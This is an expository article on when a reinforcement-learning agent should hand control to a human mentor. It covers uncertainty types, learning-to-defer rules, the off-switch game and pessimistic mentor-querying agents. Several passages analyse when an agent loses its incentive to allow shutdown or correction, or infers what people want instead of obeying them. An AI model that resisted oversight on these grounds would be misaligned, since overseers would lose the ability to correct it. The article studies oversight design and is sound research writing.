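# Handing Over Control When Risk Cannot Be Reduced: Deferral in Safe Reinforcement Learning

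## Background: known odds, high stakes and a choice of controller

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents that can do damage, either while learning or once in use. One standard precaution is the handover, in which the agent gives up control for a time and a person or a simpler, safer program acts instead. Often the reason for a handover is plain, because the person has information the agent lacks or is better at the task. The reason is harder to see when both have the exact odds of disaster and neither can get information that would improve on them.

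### Agent, reward and return

At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The usual model is the Markov decision process, which *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines by four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow a decision. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.

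The transition function is stochastic, so the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. This makes the return random, and the agent needs a way to rank policies with uncertain returns. Normally it ranks them by their average return. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards, and identifies this as an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility.

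The mean return leaves out much of the information in the return distribution, which is the full probability distribution of the return. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) argued that this distribution is fundamentally important and designed an algorithm that learns it. They were partly interested in better learning on Atari games, but the distribution also matters for safety, because two actions can have the same expected return and very different risk profiles. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point and includes the control of unmanned aircraft among its examples of where the difference matters.

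A mentor is a person or trusted policy that can advise the agent or act in its place. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) calls this role the "teacher" and notes that a teacher may be a human or a simple controller and need not be an expert in the task. The principal is the person or body on whose behalf the agent acts and whose tolerance for risk counts. A hospital might be the principal while the technician on shift is the mentor. The fallback is the person, recovery policy or safe default, such as stopping, that takes control after a handover. The mentor is often also the fallback, but a drone that loses its radio link and switches to an automatic landing routine has handed over control without consulting anyone.

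### The drone and the truck

An agent has to get medicine to a clinic by drone or truck. A successful flight gives a reward of +10, but with probability 0.02 a gust brings the drone down, which gives a reward of −200. The truck is slower and always gives +4. The agent, mentor and principal all know these figures.

Flying has an expected value of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−200) = 9.8 − 4 = 5.8, and the truck has an expected value of 4. An agent that maximises expected return therefore flies. The decision is not especially close, because the chance of a crash would have to rise from 2 to nearly 2.9 per cent before the truck had the better average.

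Each flight, however, yields either 10 or −200, never 5.8. Over a thousand deliveries, the average would be near 5.8, with about twenty crashes, whereas the truck yields 4 every time. The two return distributions differ far more in shape than in average, and the difference in shape is why anyone would consider calling a human.

### Uncertainty that learning removes and uncertainty that stays

Reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which data or a better-informed adviser could supply. Irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty is the chance in an outcome that remains however much anyone learns. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) takes an example from weather forecasting. A forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, but might put another day's chance at 20 per cent with little confidence because they lack data. The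 drone's 2 per cent is like the first forecast. An estimate for a drone with three flights in its log would be like the second.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what one takes as given. The same introduction has an example with two classes of objects that overlap when the learner measures a single feature. No amount of data settles which class an object in the overlap belongs to, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. Adding a second feature separates the classes. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, gives the rule of thumb that more samples reduce the epistemic part and more features per sample reduce the aleatoric part. For the drone, another thousand flights would confirm the 2 per cent without lowering it, but a wind sensor on the ridge might split it into a chance close to zero on most days and a much higher one on a few.

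Engineers had reached a similar view earlier. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty aleatory if the modeller does not foresee any possibility of reducing it, so the label depends partly on the modeller. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the point with an example that has two locations and a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. At the first location, every observation is a fair coin flip unrelated to the bit. At the second, the observation equals the bit. A learner who collects data only at the first location but must predict the observation at the second will always have one bit of uncertainty, though a single observation at the second location would remove it. The field's standard measure counts this uncertainty as entirely epistemic, but the standard definition says that more training data removes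 epistemic uncertainty, and here it does not. Young concludes that an uncertainty is reducible only relative to a way of getting data.

This matters once there is a mentor, because the mentor may be at the second location. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, describe a car approaching an intersection with a blocked view. However experienced the agent is, it cannot be sure whether another vehicle is coming, and they class this uncertainty as aleatoric. Their agent asks an expert for advice during training when aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty is high. But the expert in their simulator is a traffic-control program with direct access to the state of every vehicle, so it knows whether one is coming. Agents trained with this advice drove better than a baseline without it,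 which is decent evidence for consulting a mentor who can see what the agent cannot, but poor evidence about a mentor who sees exactly what the agent sees.

Researchers also disagree about whether a limited model can make uncertainty irreducible. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes two schools. One calls uncertainty aleatoric if it would remain within the chosen class of models even with infinite data. The other reserves the term for uncertainty that no model could remove, because the inputs lack the information. Under the first definition, the gust might count as irreducible merely because the drone's software represents wind too crudely, and a mentor with a better wind model could then help. The drone example needs the stricter definition. Its 2 per cent is irreducible given all the information the agent and mentor can obtain, because the ridge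 has no sensor and the mentor has no better forecast.

### Irreducible and unavoidable

A risk can be avoidable even when nobody can make its outcome more certain. Nobody can reduce the uncertainty about the gust, but anyone can avoid the risk by leaving the drone on the ground and using the truck instead.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, who mapped 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning, separate domain risk from exploration risk. Domain risk exists where the same action in the same state could, by chance, have turned out better. Exploration risk covers bad outcomes in situations the agent does not yet know, and enough knowledge can eliminate it. Their example is an agent that falls into a hole. If the ground is deterministic, the agent can learn where the hole is and always avoid it. A drone crash is a domain risk, since the same take-off can lead to +10 or −200. Their definition of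 domain risk deliberately leaves out the agent's ability to decide, so it does not show whether a safer action was available.

That requires comparing policies. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) defines the risk of a state under a given policy as the probability that an agent following the policy ends in an error state. One can then look for a policy with minimum risk. Unavoidable risk is the chance of harm that remains under that policy, when the best available controller takes the safest available action.

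Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, compute a quantity of this kind for patients in intensive care. They give a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 for everything else, with no discounting, and ask for the best achievable value after each treatment. With the sign flipped, that value is the minimum probability of death once the doctor has given the treatment. It is the sum of three probabilities:

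- the treatment is followed at once by death;
- it takes the patient into a "dead-end", a state from which death is certain whatever anyone does later;
- death comes later by bad luck, although every later treatment is the best one.

In the drone example, where a crash takes the place of death, the minimum risk is 0.02 for flying and 0 for the truck. The unavoidable risk is the smaller of the two, zero. If there were no truck and the medicine had to go out, the unavoidable risk would be 0.02, unless another controller could handle gusts better.

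The dead-end state also shows how little uncertainty has to do with whether harm can be avoided. A patient in a dead-end faces no uncertainty about the outcome, and the harm is unavoidable. Before that point, there may be a lot of avoidable harm. Fatemi and colleagues analysed the records of septic patients and found that 12 per cent of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced the chance of survival. That figure comes from value functions learned from past records, not from trials, so it is better evidence that there was avoidable harm than of exactly how much.

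Catastrophes can also become unavoidable as time passes. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a study of human intervention in Atari games, distinguishes catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment from those settled much earlier. In Pong, a lost point often results from an error hundreds of frames earlier. Similarly, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a handover can recover the most value before the agent commits itself. The truck is an alternative only until the drone takes off, so the relevant handovers here happen on the ground.

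### The question and where it came from

Should the agent hand the decision about the drone to the mentor, even though the mentor knows no more than it does? Researchers have mostly approached this question from two directions without asking it directly.

The older direction changes what the agent maximises. García and Fernández trace it back to Howard and Matheson, who replaced expected return with an exponential utility function in 1972. Within reinforcement learning, Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that expected value can be a "treacherous" criterion and complained that most researchers in the field had not addressed the problem. In one of Heger's examples, two policies have expected returns of 311 + 2γ and 310 + 2γ, so an agent that maximises expected return picks the first. But the first policy can return as little as 44 + 2γ, while the second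 never returns less than 310 + 2γ. Heger proposed choosing the policy with the best worst-case return.

In the drone example, the worst-case criterion selects the truck because 4 is higher than −200. It would still select the truck if the chance of a crash were one in a billion, which is why *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* later found the criterion typically too restrictive. Milder criteria followed, such as CVaR, the average outcome in the worst fraction of cases. Under all of these criteria, the agent keeps control and only becomes more careful.

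The other direction is to involve a person. García and Fernández's classification puts advice from a teacher among the methods that change how an agent explores while it learns, separate from those that change its objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential list of research problems, also lists risk-sensitive criteria and human oversight as separate remedies under safe exploration. It describes a quadcopter that can experiment freely at a good height because "a human or another policy" has time to rescue it. This is a fallback, though the paper does not call it one. The difficulties it raises about human oversight are practical. An agent may take too many risky actions, or take them too fast, for people to check, and it needs something safe to do while it waits. The paper does not discuss whether a person should decide when the odds are already known.

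The two directions come closest in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), which lists a high probability of getting a reward below some threshold among the occasions for an agent to ask for help. An agent can meet that condition while knowing its odds perfectly, as the drone does. García and Fernández describe a method of this sort by Hans and colleagues from 2008, in which a transition counts as fatal if its reward falls below a set threshold. The teacher there is a policy that maximises the lowest future reward rather than the return. Because its objective differs from the learner's, the teacher can act differently without knowing more.

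Recent work on deferral pays more attention to what the other party is good at. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), which concerns prediction tasks, treats deferral as useful only to the extent that the expert handles the task better than the model, so ambiguity alone is not enough to justify it. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) considers the choice of controller over time, starting from the log of a coding agent that tried to read a file at the wrong path although an earlier search had found the right one. A supervisor who sees this has a reason to step in, because a person could catch the mistake.

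The drone's odds and arithmetic are correct. If deferral is worthwhile only when the other party knows more or performs better, the drone has no reason to defer to the mentor here. But the mentor might still look at the same 2 per cent and the same −200 and choose to send the truck.

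## What a handover can change when no one can learn more

A mentor who sends the truck changes the outcome without learning anything about the wind. Decision analysis, the applied study of how to choose under uncertainty, distinguishes the value of information, which is the most a decision maker should pay to observe something before choosing, from the value of control, which is the most they should pay to influence it. Shachter and Heckerman (2016), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, use the field's fanciful names, clairvoyance for the observation and wizardry for the power to set the odds.

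### What foresight and control would be worth

If a clairvoyant could foresee the gust, the agent would fly on the 98 per cent of days without one, for +10, and send the truck on the rest, for +4. It would average 9.88, which is 4.08 more than it gets by always flying. If a wizard could prevent the gust, the agent would fly every day for +10, a gain of 4.2 over the same baseline.

Learning that no gust is coming raises the expected value from 5.8 to 10, a gain of 4.2, while learning that one is coming lowers it to 4, a loss of 1.8. The value of perfect information is the average of these two changes, weighted by their probabilities, and the value of control is the better of the two. Ezawa (2013) explains this relationship in general terms in *Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams*.

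But no one can supply the information worth 4.08, because the mentor has no better forecast than the agent, so the information on offer is worth zero. Even real information can be worth nothing if it doesn't change the decision. Suppose a forecaster could pick out the one day in three when the chance of a crash is 1 per cent, with 2.5 per cent on the others. An agent that maximises expected return would fly on both kinds of day, because the truck has the better average only when the chance of a crash is above about 2.9 per cent. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) gives the condition for advice that carries a fee, which is worth getting only if it reduces expected loss by more than the fee.

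So when the odds are already known, a handover is worthwhile only if it changes what happens. It can do this in more than one way. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) distinguishes forcing a variable to a single outcome from the broader control of choosing how it responds to other variables, and describes a case where only the broader control can be valuable. An automatic landing routine is close to forcing a single outcome, while a pilot who corrects for each gust as it arrives has the broader control.

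The usual rule for deferral is to hand over if the agent's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the penalty for calling the expert. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* presents this as Chow's rule, after work from 1970. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* uses a similar quantity, the "intervention advantage", which is the expected utility if someone intervenes minus the expected utility if the agent carries on. This advantage can differ between two situations with the same chance of failure, because an agent can close a file it opened by mistake but cannot recall an email sent to the wrong person.

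### Four handovers that cost 1

Suppose each handover costs 1, for the person's time and the delay.

In the simplest case, a human pilot takes over and flies the same route with the same 2 per cent chance of a crash. The handover lowers the value of the flight from 5.8 to 4.8. It is a loss however much the principal fears a crash, because it makes both outcomes worse by 1 without changing their odds.

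Handing over to a better pilot can be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything more about the gust, because the pilot copes with it better. If the pilot crashes only 1 per cent of the time, the flight is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−200) = 7.9, or 6.9 after subtracting 1 for calling the pilot. That is more than the 5.8 expected without a handover. Each percentage point off the crash rate adds 2.1, so the pilot is worth calling only if the rate is below roughly 1.5 per cent. The comparison can also change during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the standard rule to experts whose accuracy varies, so that the model defers according to how reliable the expert is at that moment. A pilot whose crash rate rises from 1 per cent in the morning to 1.6 per cent by the end of the day is worth calling only for the earlier flights.

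Now suppose the pilot is no better than the drone, but only a human may send the truck, perhaps because the hospital gave the drone no access to its vehicles. The handover then adds an option that the agent lacked. If the person sends the truck, the result is 4 − 1 = 3, against an average of 5.8 for flying. But the 3 is certain, and flying has a 2 per cent chance of −200, so someone who cares enough about the tail will prefer the truck. A principal who treats a crash as a loss of more than 340, not 200, should want the handover. If the agent could send the truck itself, the threshold would be 290. A principal whose figure is between 290 and 340 would want the truck only if it did not require a handover. All of this assumes that the person does send the truck. If they look at the averages and fly anyway, the handover only lowers the hospital's result by 1.

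In the last case, the agent may send the truck but does not know the principal's tolerance for risk. The principal is equally likely to value flying at its average of 5.8 or to refuse it. If the agent asks first, it flies half the time, for 5.8, and sends the truck the other half, for 4. The average is 4.9 before the cost of asking, compared with 4 for sending the truck without asking. Asking is therefore better only if it costs less than 0.9. The standard cost is 1, so the agent should send the truck without asking.

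The 0.9 gain from asking also assumes that flying without asking would be the worse choice on average. This holds if a principal who would refuse values flying at 2.2 or less. If that principal values it at 3, flying without asking averages 4.4, and asking gains only 0.5.

This case contains reducible uncertainty after all. It is uncertainty about the principal and not about the world, and the principal can remove it with one word. The gust is exactly as likely after the answer as before.

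The value of asking also depends on how the person responds. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that does not know how risk-averse its operator is and whose payoff falls by 100 if it asks her. The robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way, which makes a fast grasp worth −840 on average. The operator cannot see the bracket. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent and the value of a safe grasp at 430, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 from going ahead and would approve. The robot anticipates this and makes the grasp without asking. If the two had a firm understanding that the robot asks only when there is danger, she would stop it and both would be better off. The drone has no hidden hazard to report, but asking would also gain nothing if the principal approved every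 request out of habit.

### The off-switch game

The best-known account of why an agent would defer to a person is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a one-round game in which a robot has three options. It can act at once, which gives the human a utility of U. It can switch itself off, which gives 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, but it is unsure what U is. A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0.

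The robot's incentive to wait, written Δ, is the expected utility of waiting minus that of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, Δ is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either above or below zero. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant thinks its user's utility from an expensive hotel is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, the user accepts 60 per cent of the time, with an average utility of 30, so asking is worth 18 on average.

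The drone example in which the principal's tolerance is unknown is an instance of this game, with the truck as the option worth zero. Flying is worth 1.8 more than the truck to one possible principal and much less than the truck to the other, and Δ is 0.9, as found above.

The robot has no incentive to wait once it is certain of U. If U is known to be 1.8, a rational human will always approve, so waiting gains nothing. If the human wrongly refuses one time in ten, waiting lowers expected utility by 0.18 per request, even if asking has no other drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that under certainty, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational. Their example of an irrational human is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch.

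For a human who sometimes errs, and a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

E[π′(U)] measures how strongly the human's approval rises with U, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. As σ² goes to zero, the first term vanishes, leaving only the loss from being overruled.

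σ² measures the robot's uncertainty about U, the value the human places on the whole gamble, so it does not include the drone's 2 per cent chance of crashing. If a crash were half as likely but meant a loss of 410 instead of 200, the average would still be 5.8, though the worst outcome would be about twice as bad. A robot that knew the human judged gambles by their average would have no more reason to wait than before. The off-switch game therefore explains deferral by an agent that is unsure what people want, but does not support deferring merely because the stakes are high.

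*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the off-switch game to players who each see only part of the situation. Garber and colleagues prove that if the human's observations add nothing to the AI's, there is an optimal arrangement in which the AI never waits. This holds even if neither knows the full state, so it covers the pilot with the same 2 per cent. Likewise, if the AI's observations add nothing to the human's, there is an optimal arrangement in which the AI always waits. When both see the same things, both results apply, and it makes no difference who decides unless the handover itself lowers the payoff. They assume that handovers do not lower the payoff and that the human is rational, and both assumptions favour deferral.

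Their model counts the human's own preferences among the things the human can observe, so an AI that doesn't know its principal's tolerance for risk has reason to ask. When each side knows something the other does not, the best arrangement can be for the AI to make some decisions itself and leave others to the human. In one of their examples, an AI has code for deleting files and knows which version of the operating system the code suits, but only the user knows which version is running. If the AI always waits for the user's approval, it scores 1 on average. It averages 1.75 if it runs the older type of code immediately, since that fails harmlessly on the wrong system, and waits for approval only with the newer type, which can crash the computer.

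Later work also finds that the incentive depends on uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain. A very uncertain robot has a strong incentive to wait, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that it is too inefficient to be useful. The incentive can also be fragile. When Neth makes the assistant 90 per cent sure that the user wants the hotel, asking is worth 40.5 and booking outright is worth 40, so a 1.2 per cent chance of a misleading answer is enough to cancel the advantage.

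Every answer teaches the agent something about the principal and so weakens its reason to ask again. Once it has learned all it can from the principal's behaviour, it acts as though it had a fixed objective, and if it has drawn the wrong conclusion, it will have no reason to accept a correction. The drone's uncertainty about the principal can therefore justify asking early on, but not indefinitely.

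### Authority, consent and accountability

Designers can also make an agent defer by rewarding deference. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent chooses between acting and asking, and the rewards it has learned give it an incentive to allow oversight even without uncertainty about preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) specifies a small set of utilities that guarantees the assistant will accept correction and shutdown in a one-round off-switch game. In the drone example, a bonus of more than 1 for leaving the decision to a person would make the agent hand over even to the pilot with the same 2 per cent, but it would not explain why a principal should want the agent to do so.

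One explanation is that the human has the authority to decide and the machine does not. A hospital may have ruled that only its dispatcher can approve a flight over a public road. A drone that takes off without approval has broken the rule even if its figures are right and it lands safely. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, say that a self-driving car should defer to its owner when she takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual mode by accident. Authority is easy to confuse with competence here because the owner also drives better than the child. They are different, since a neighbour who drives better than the owner still has no right to take the wheel.

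If there are houses under the ridge, their occupants bear some of the 2 per cent risk, and whether they have agreed to it can affect whether the flight is acceptable. Handing control to the technician on shift does not by itself supply that agreement, because being human does not entitle the technician to consent for the occupants unless they have given the technician that role.

Accountability means that if the drone crashes, somebody should be able to explain why it was in the air and answer for the decision if it was a bad one. A person who weighed the flight and could have refused it can do both. Handing the decision to a technician who clears forty requests an hour mostly shifts the blame to someone who can't.

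These reasons still apply when the odds are fixed, because none of them requires the person to know more or fly better. They are weaker arguments for a handover on every flight, because the hospital can address them in advance. It can authorise any flight with a crash risk of 2 per cent or less, much as it gives staff standing orders. It can also ask the residents once and name a manager who answers for the policy. A handover is then necessary only for flights the standing permission does not cover, or where the hospital has deliberately kept the decision for a person.

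### The argument that deferral is superfluous

The strongest objection to handing over is that the agent could take the safer action itself. If the problem with flying is a 2 per cent chance of −200, an agent that gives enough weight to bad outcomes will send the truck and get 4. Calling a person who then sends the same truck gets 3. If the principal does not mind that risk, the agent should fly, and the call is again unnecessary. The person might even make things worse by applying their own tolerance for risk instead of the principal's. Software applies the same criterion every time, and the principal can inspect it before the first flight.

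This view has considerable theoretical support. Besides the result on redundant observations, Milli and colleagues show that a robot that infers what a person wants from their orders and acts on its best estimate does at least as well on average as one that follows every order. The two do equally well only when they act identically, which happens if the person never makes a mistake.

The objection is right when the agent can take the safer action itself, the agent knows the principal's tolerance, the mentor is no better at the task, and nobody has reserved the decision for a person. The plain drone example meets these conditions once the principal has named a tolerance. The handover keeps its value when the mentor is the better pilot, because no criterion can give the agent that pilot's 1 per cent crash rate. Where only a human may send the truck, the objection becomes a reason for the hospital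 to give the agent access to the truck, which would raise the 3 to a 4.

Knowing the principal's tolerance is the hard condition to meet, because an agent can be certain of it and wrong. The result from Milli and colleagues assumes that the robot correctly models what the person might care about. When they removed features from that model, the robot became less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. When they added irrelevant features, it became more obedient and still did better than a robot that simply obeyed. Suppose the drone's model covers crashes and delivery times, but the hospital also cares a great deal about whether the drone comes down in a school playground. The agent will compute 5.8 with full confidence, and checking its arithmetic won't reveal the omission, though a dispatcher's refusal of the flight might.

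A cautious criterion can also weaken the agent's reason to ask. An agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free information before it chooses, provided it is sure to update correctly. Neth points out that this guarantee fails for decision rules that weight the worst cases more heavily than their probabilities, because an agent using one may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it. CVaR is such a rule, so an agent that uses it might decline to ask whether it is being as careful as the principal wants, even when asking is free.

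## How asking in order to learn differs

The agent and the mentor know the drone's odds because somebody has flown it many times. Most theory about asking a mentor for help deals with an earlier stage, when the agent does not yet know what its actions lead to. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this stage with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing it has seen shows which is which. Trial and error is useless here because a wrong first try is permanent. A mentor who knows the right action can demonstrate it once, and the agent need not ask about it again.

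But if the agent hands over because of a 2 per cent chance of a gust over the ridge, which nobody can reduce, it will have the same reason to hand over tomorrow.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that starts with many world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow any course of action. The agent gives each model a weight, the current probability that the model is true, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. To choose an action, it takes models from the highest weight down until their combined weight exceeds a fixed fraction β. For every policy, it finds the lowest expected return under any of these models, then follows the policy for which this lowest return is highest. Cohen and Hutter call an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic".

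Suppose the drone is new, and the models in this set give crash rates of 1, 2 and 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, flying is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −0.5, so the agent sends the truck, which is worth 4. This is safe, but the agent learns nothing about the drone. Pessimism discourages exploration, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor who can show the agent what else is possible.

At each step the agent decides whether to defer by comparing three numbers:

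- X is the value of following the mentor's policy, according to one world-model and one model of the mentor that the agent draws at random from its current beliefs.
- Y is the agent's own pessimistic value, the highest of the lowest figures.
- Z is random noise, always positive.

The agent defers if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0. With the new drone, Y is 4. If the agent draws the 2 per cent world and a mentor who flies, X is 5.8, and the agent defers when Z is below 1.8. Cohen and Hutter scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and suggest noise spread evenly between 0 and 2, or between 0 and about 420 points on the drone's scale, so after such a draw the agent defers only about 0.4 per cent of the time. Y = 0 means that for every policy, some plausible model predicts no reward ever again. This happens only finitely often, because actual rewards always stay above a small positive number.

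Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. That probability is roughly the chance that the mentor could do much better than the agent's pessimistic plan, so it shrinks as the agent catches up. Both results are asymptotic and give no bound on how long this takes.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as launching the drone with ice on its rotors. One of the agent's world-models matches reality until the first icy launch and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. As long as nobody has launched with ice, this model fits the evidence exactly as well as the true one, so the ratio of their weights never changes. If β is close enough to 1, the model stays in the set, and an icy launch has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then does something else, or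 defers if every other option also has a pessimistic value of zero.

The probability that the agent is never the first to cause the event is at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, where w is the doom model's initial weight. If w is 0.001 and β is 0.9999, this lower bound is 90 per cent. The designers need not have thought of ice, though the event must be simple enough for the agent's models to detect. However, this agent could run only with a very simple collection of models.

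### Why a known 2 per cent does not trigger a request

The agent is pessimistic about which model is true, but it is neutral about risk within each model. It computes the expected return under each model, so a 2 per cent chance of −200 counts for exactly −4. After thousands of flights, the crash rate is near 2 per cent in every model with appreciable weight. The lowest expected return for flying is then close to 5.8, and the agent flies.

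The agent also has no reason to defer. If the mentor would fly, X and Y are both about 5.8, and if the mentor would send the truck, X is only 4. If the penalty for a crash were 2,000 instead of 200, flying would be worth −30.2 and the agent would send the truck, again without asking. The size of a known loss can change what this agent does, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to consult anyone.

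The mentor's own caution has little effect on the agent either. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns ½. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. Similarly, if a dispatcher sent the truck every other day out of unease about crashes, the agent would still fly every day once it knew the odds. A mentor who never flew would have a lasting effect, because flying would remain unprecedented and a sufficiently pessimistic agent would avoid it. It would avoid flying because it did not know what might follow a flight, and the 2 per cent would not affect its choice.

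The guarantee about unprecedented events does not cover the gust. Cohen and Hutter define an event by the history so far and the action chosen, so launching with ice counts as an event, but a gust is part of the environment's response to the launch. If the event were instead defined as "a crash has just happened", the theorem would ensure only that the mentor probably makes the next decision, after the drone has crashed. Before the first crash, the agent may still refuse to fly because some plausible model predicts that a crash would lead to permanent ruin. This uncertainty about the consequences is reducible, and it ends when a drone crashes and the hospital sends up a replacement.

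*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a simpler agent whose trigger looks more like a response to risk. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. It hands over to a mentor whenever the value it predicts falls to −1 or below. If L is 999, a 0.2 per cent belief that every future reward will be −999 is enough to trigger the handover.

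A well-understood crash can never trigger a safety handover, however likely it is. The worst real outcome scores 0, so an agent with accurate models never predicts a value below 0. Predictions below 0 arise only in situations new enough that the agent cannot rule out disaster. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of safety handovers is finite even if the agent runs forever. The agent also follows its mentor at random in order to learn, starting each spell with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, which is 10 per cent at step 1,000 and 1 per cent at step 1,000,000.

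### Maximising the chance of avoiding catastrophe

Cohen and Hutter's agent adds up rewards, so a large enough gain can outweigh a disaster. The agent in Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) instead tries to maximise the product of its payoffs. The payoff in each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, given that none has happened so far, so the product is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

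At each step the agent observes an input, such as the weather and the load, and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks to go to zero as the number of steps T grows.

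For an answer to be of any use later, it has to carry over to other inputs. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption about this local generalisation. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a there, then for any two inputs

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

The left side is what the agent loses by using the mentor's answer for x′ when the input is x. The right side is the distance between the inputs multiplied by a constant L (unrelated to Ebtekar and Cohen's L). Suppose the mentor has shown what to do in a wind of 12 metres per second, and L is 0.01 per metre per second. Using the same answer at 12.5 metres per second lowers safety by at most half a percentage point.

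This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1, so in the worst case it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the inputs into many narrow sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent cannot use an answer in one section to find the correct action in the next. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong action has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe on average. An agent that asks in only a few hundred sections must guess in the rest and is wrong about half the time. Half a million errors reduce its chance of survival to about 4 in a million, while the mentor is certain to survive.

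The positive theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning, where no mistake is catastrophic. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension with inputs that are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how complicated a class of rules is. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy, lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, and usually follows a policy drawn according to the weights. It asks on a small random share of steps to keep the weights up to date. It also asks when it is about to take an action that it has not seen the mentor choose on a close enough input. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes and the distance rule limits how bad each one is, so the total regret and the query rate both go to zero.

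How quickly this happens depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe the input. The number of queries grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps with one dimension would require about 100,000 queries and give a regret of 0.01. With ten dimensions, they would require about 720,000 queries and give a regret of 0.52, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

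### Zero regret with an unsafe mentor

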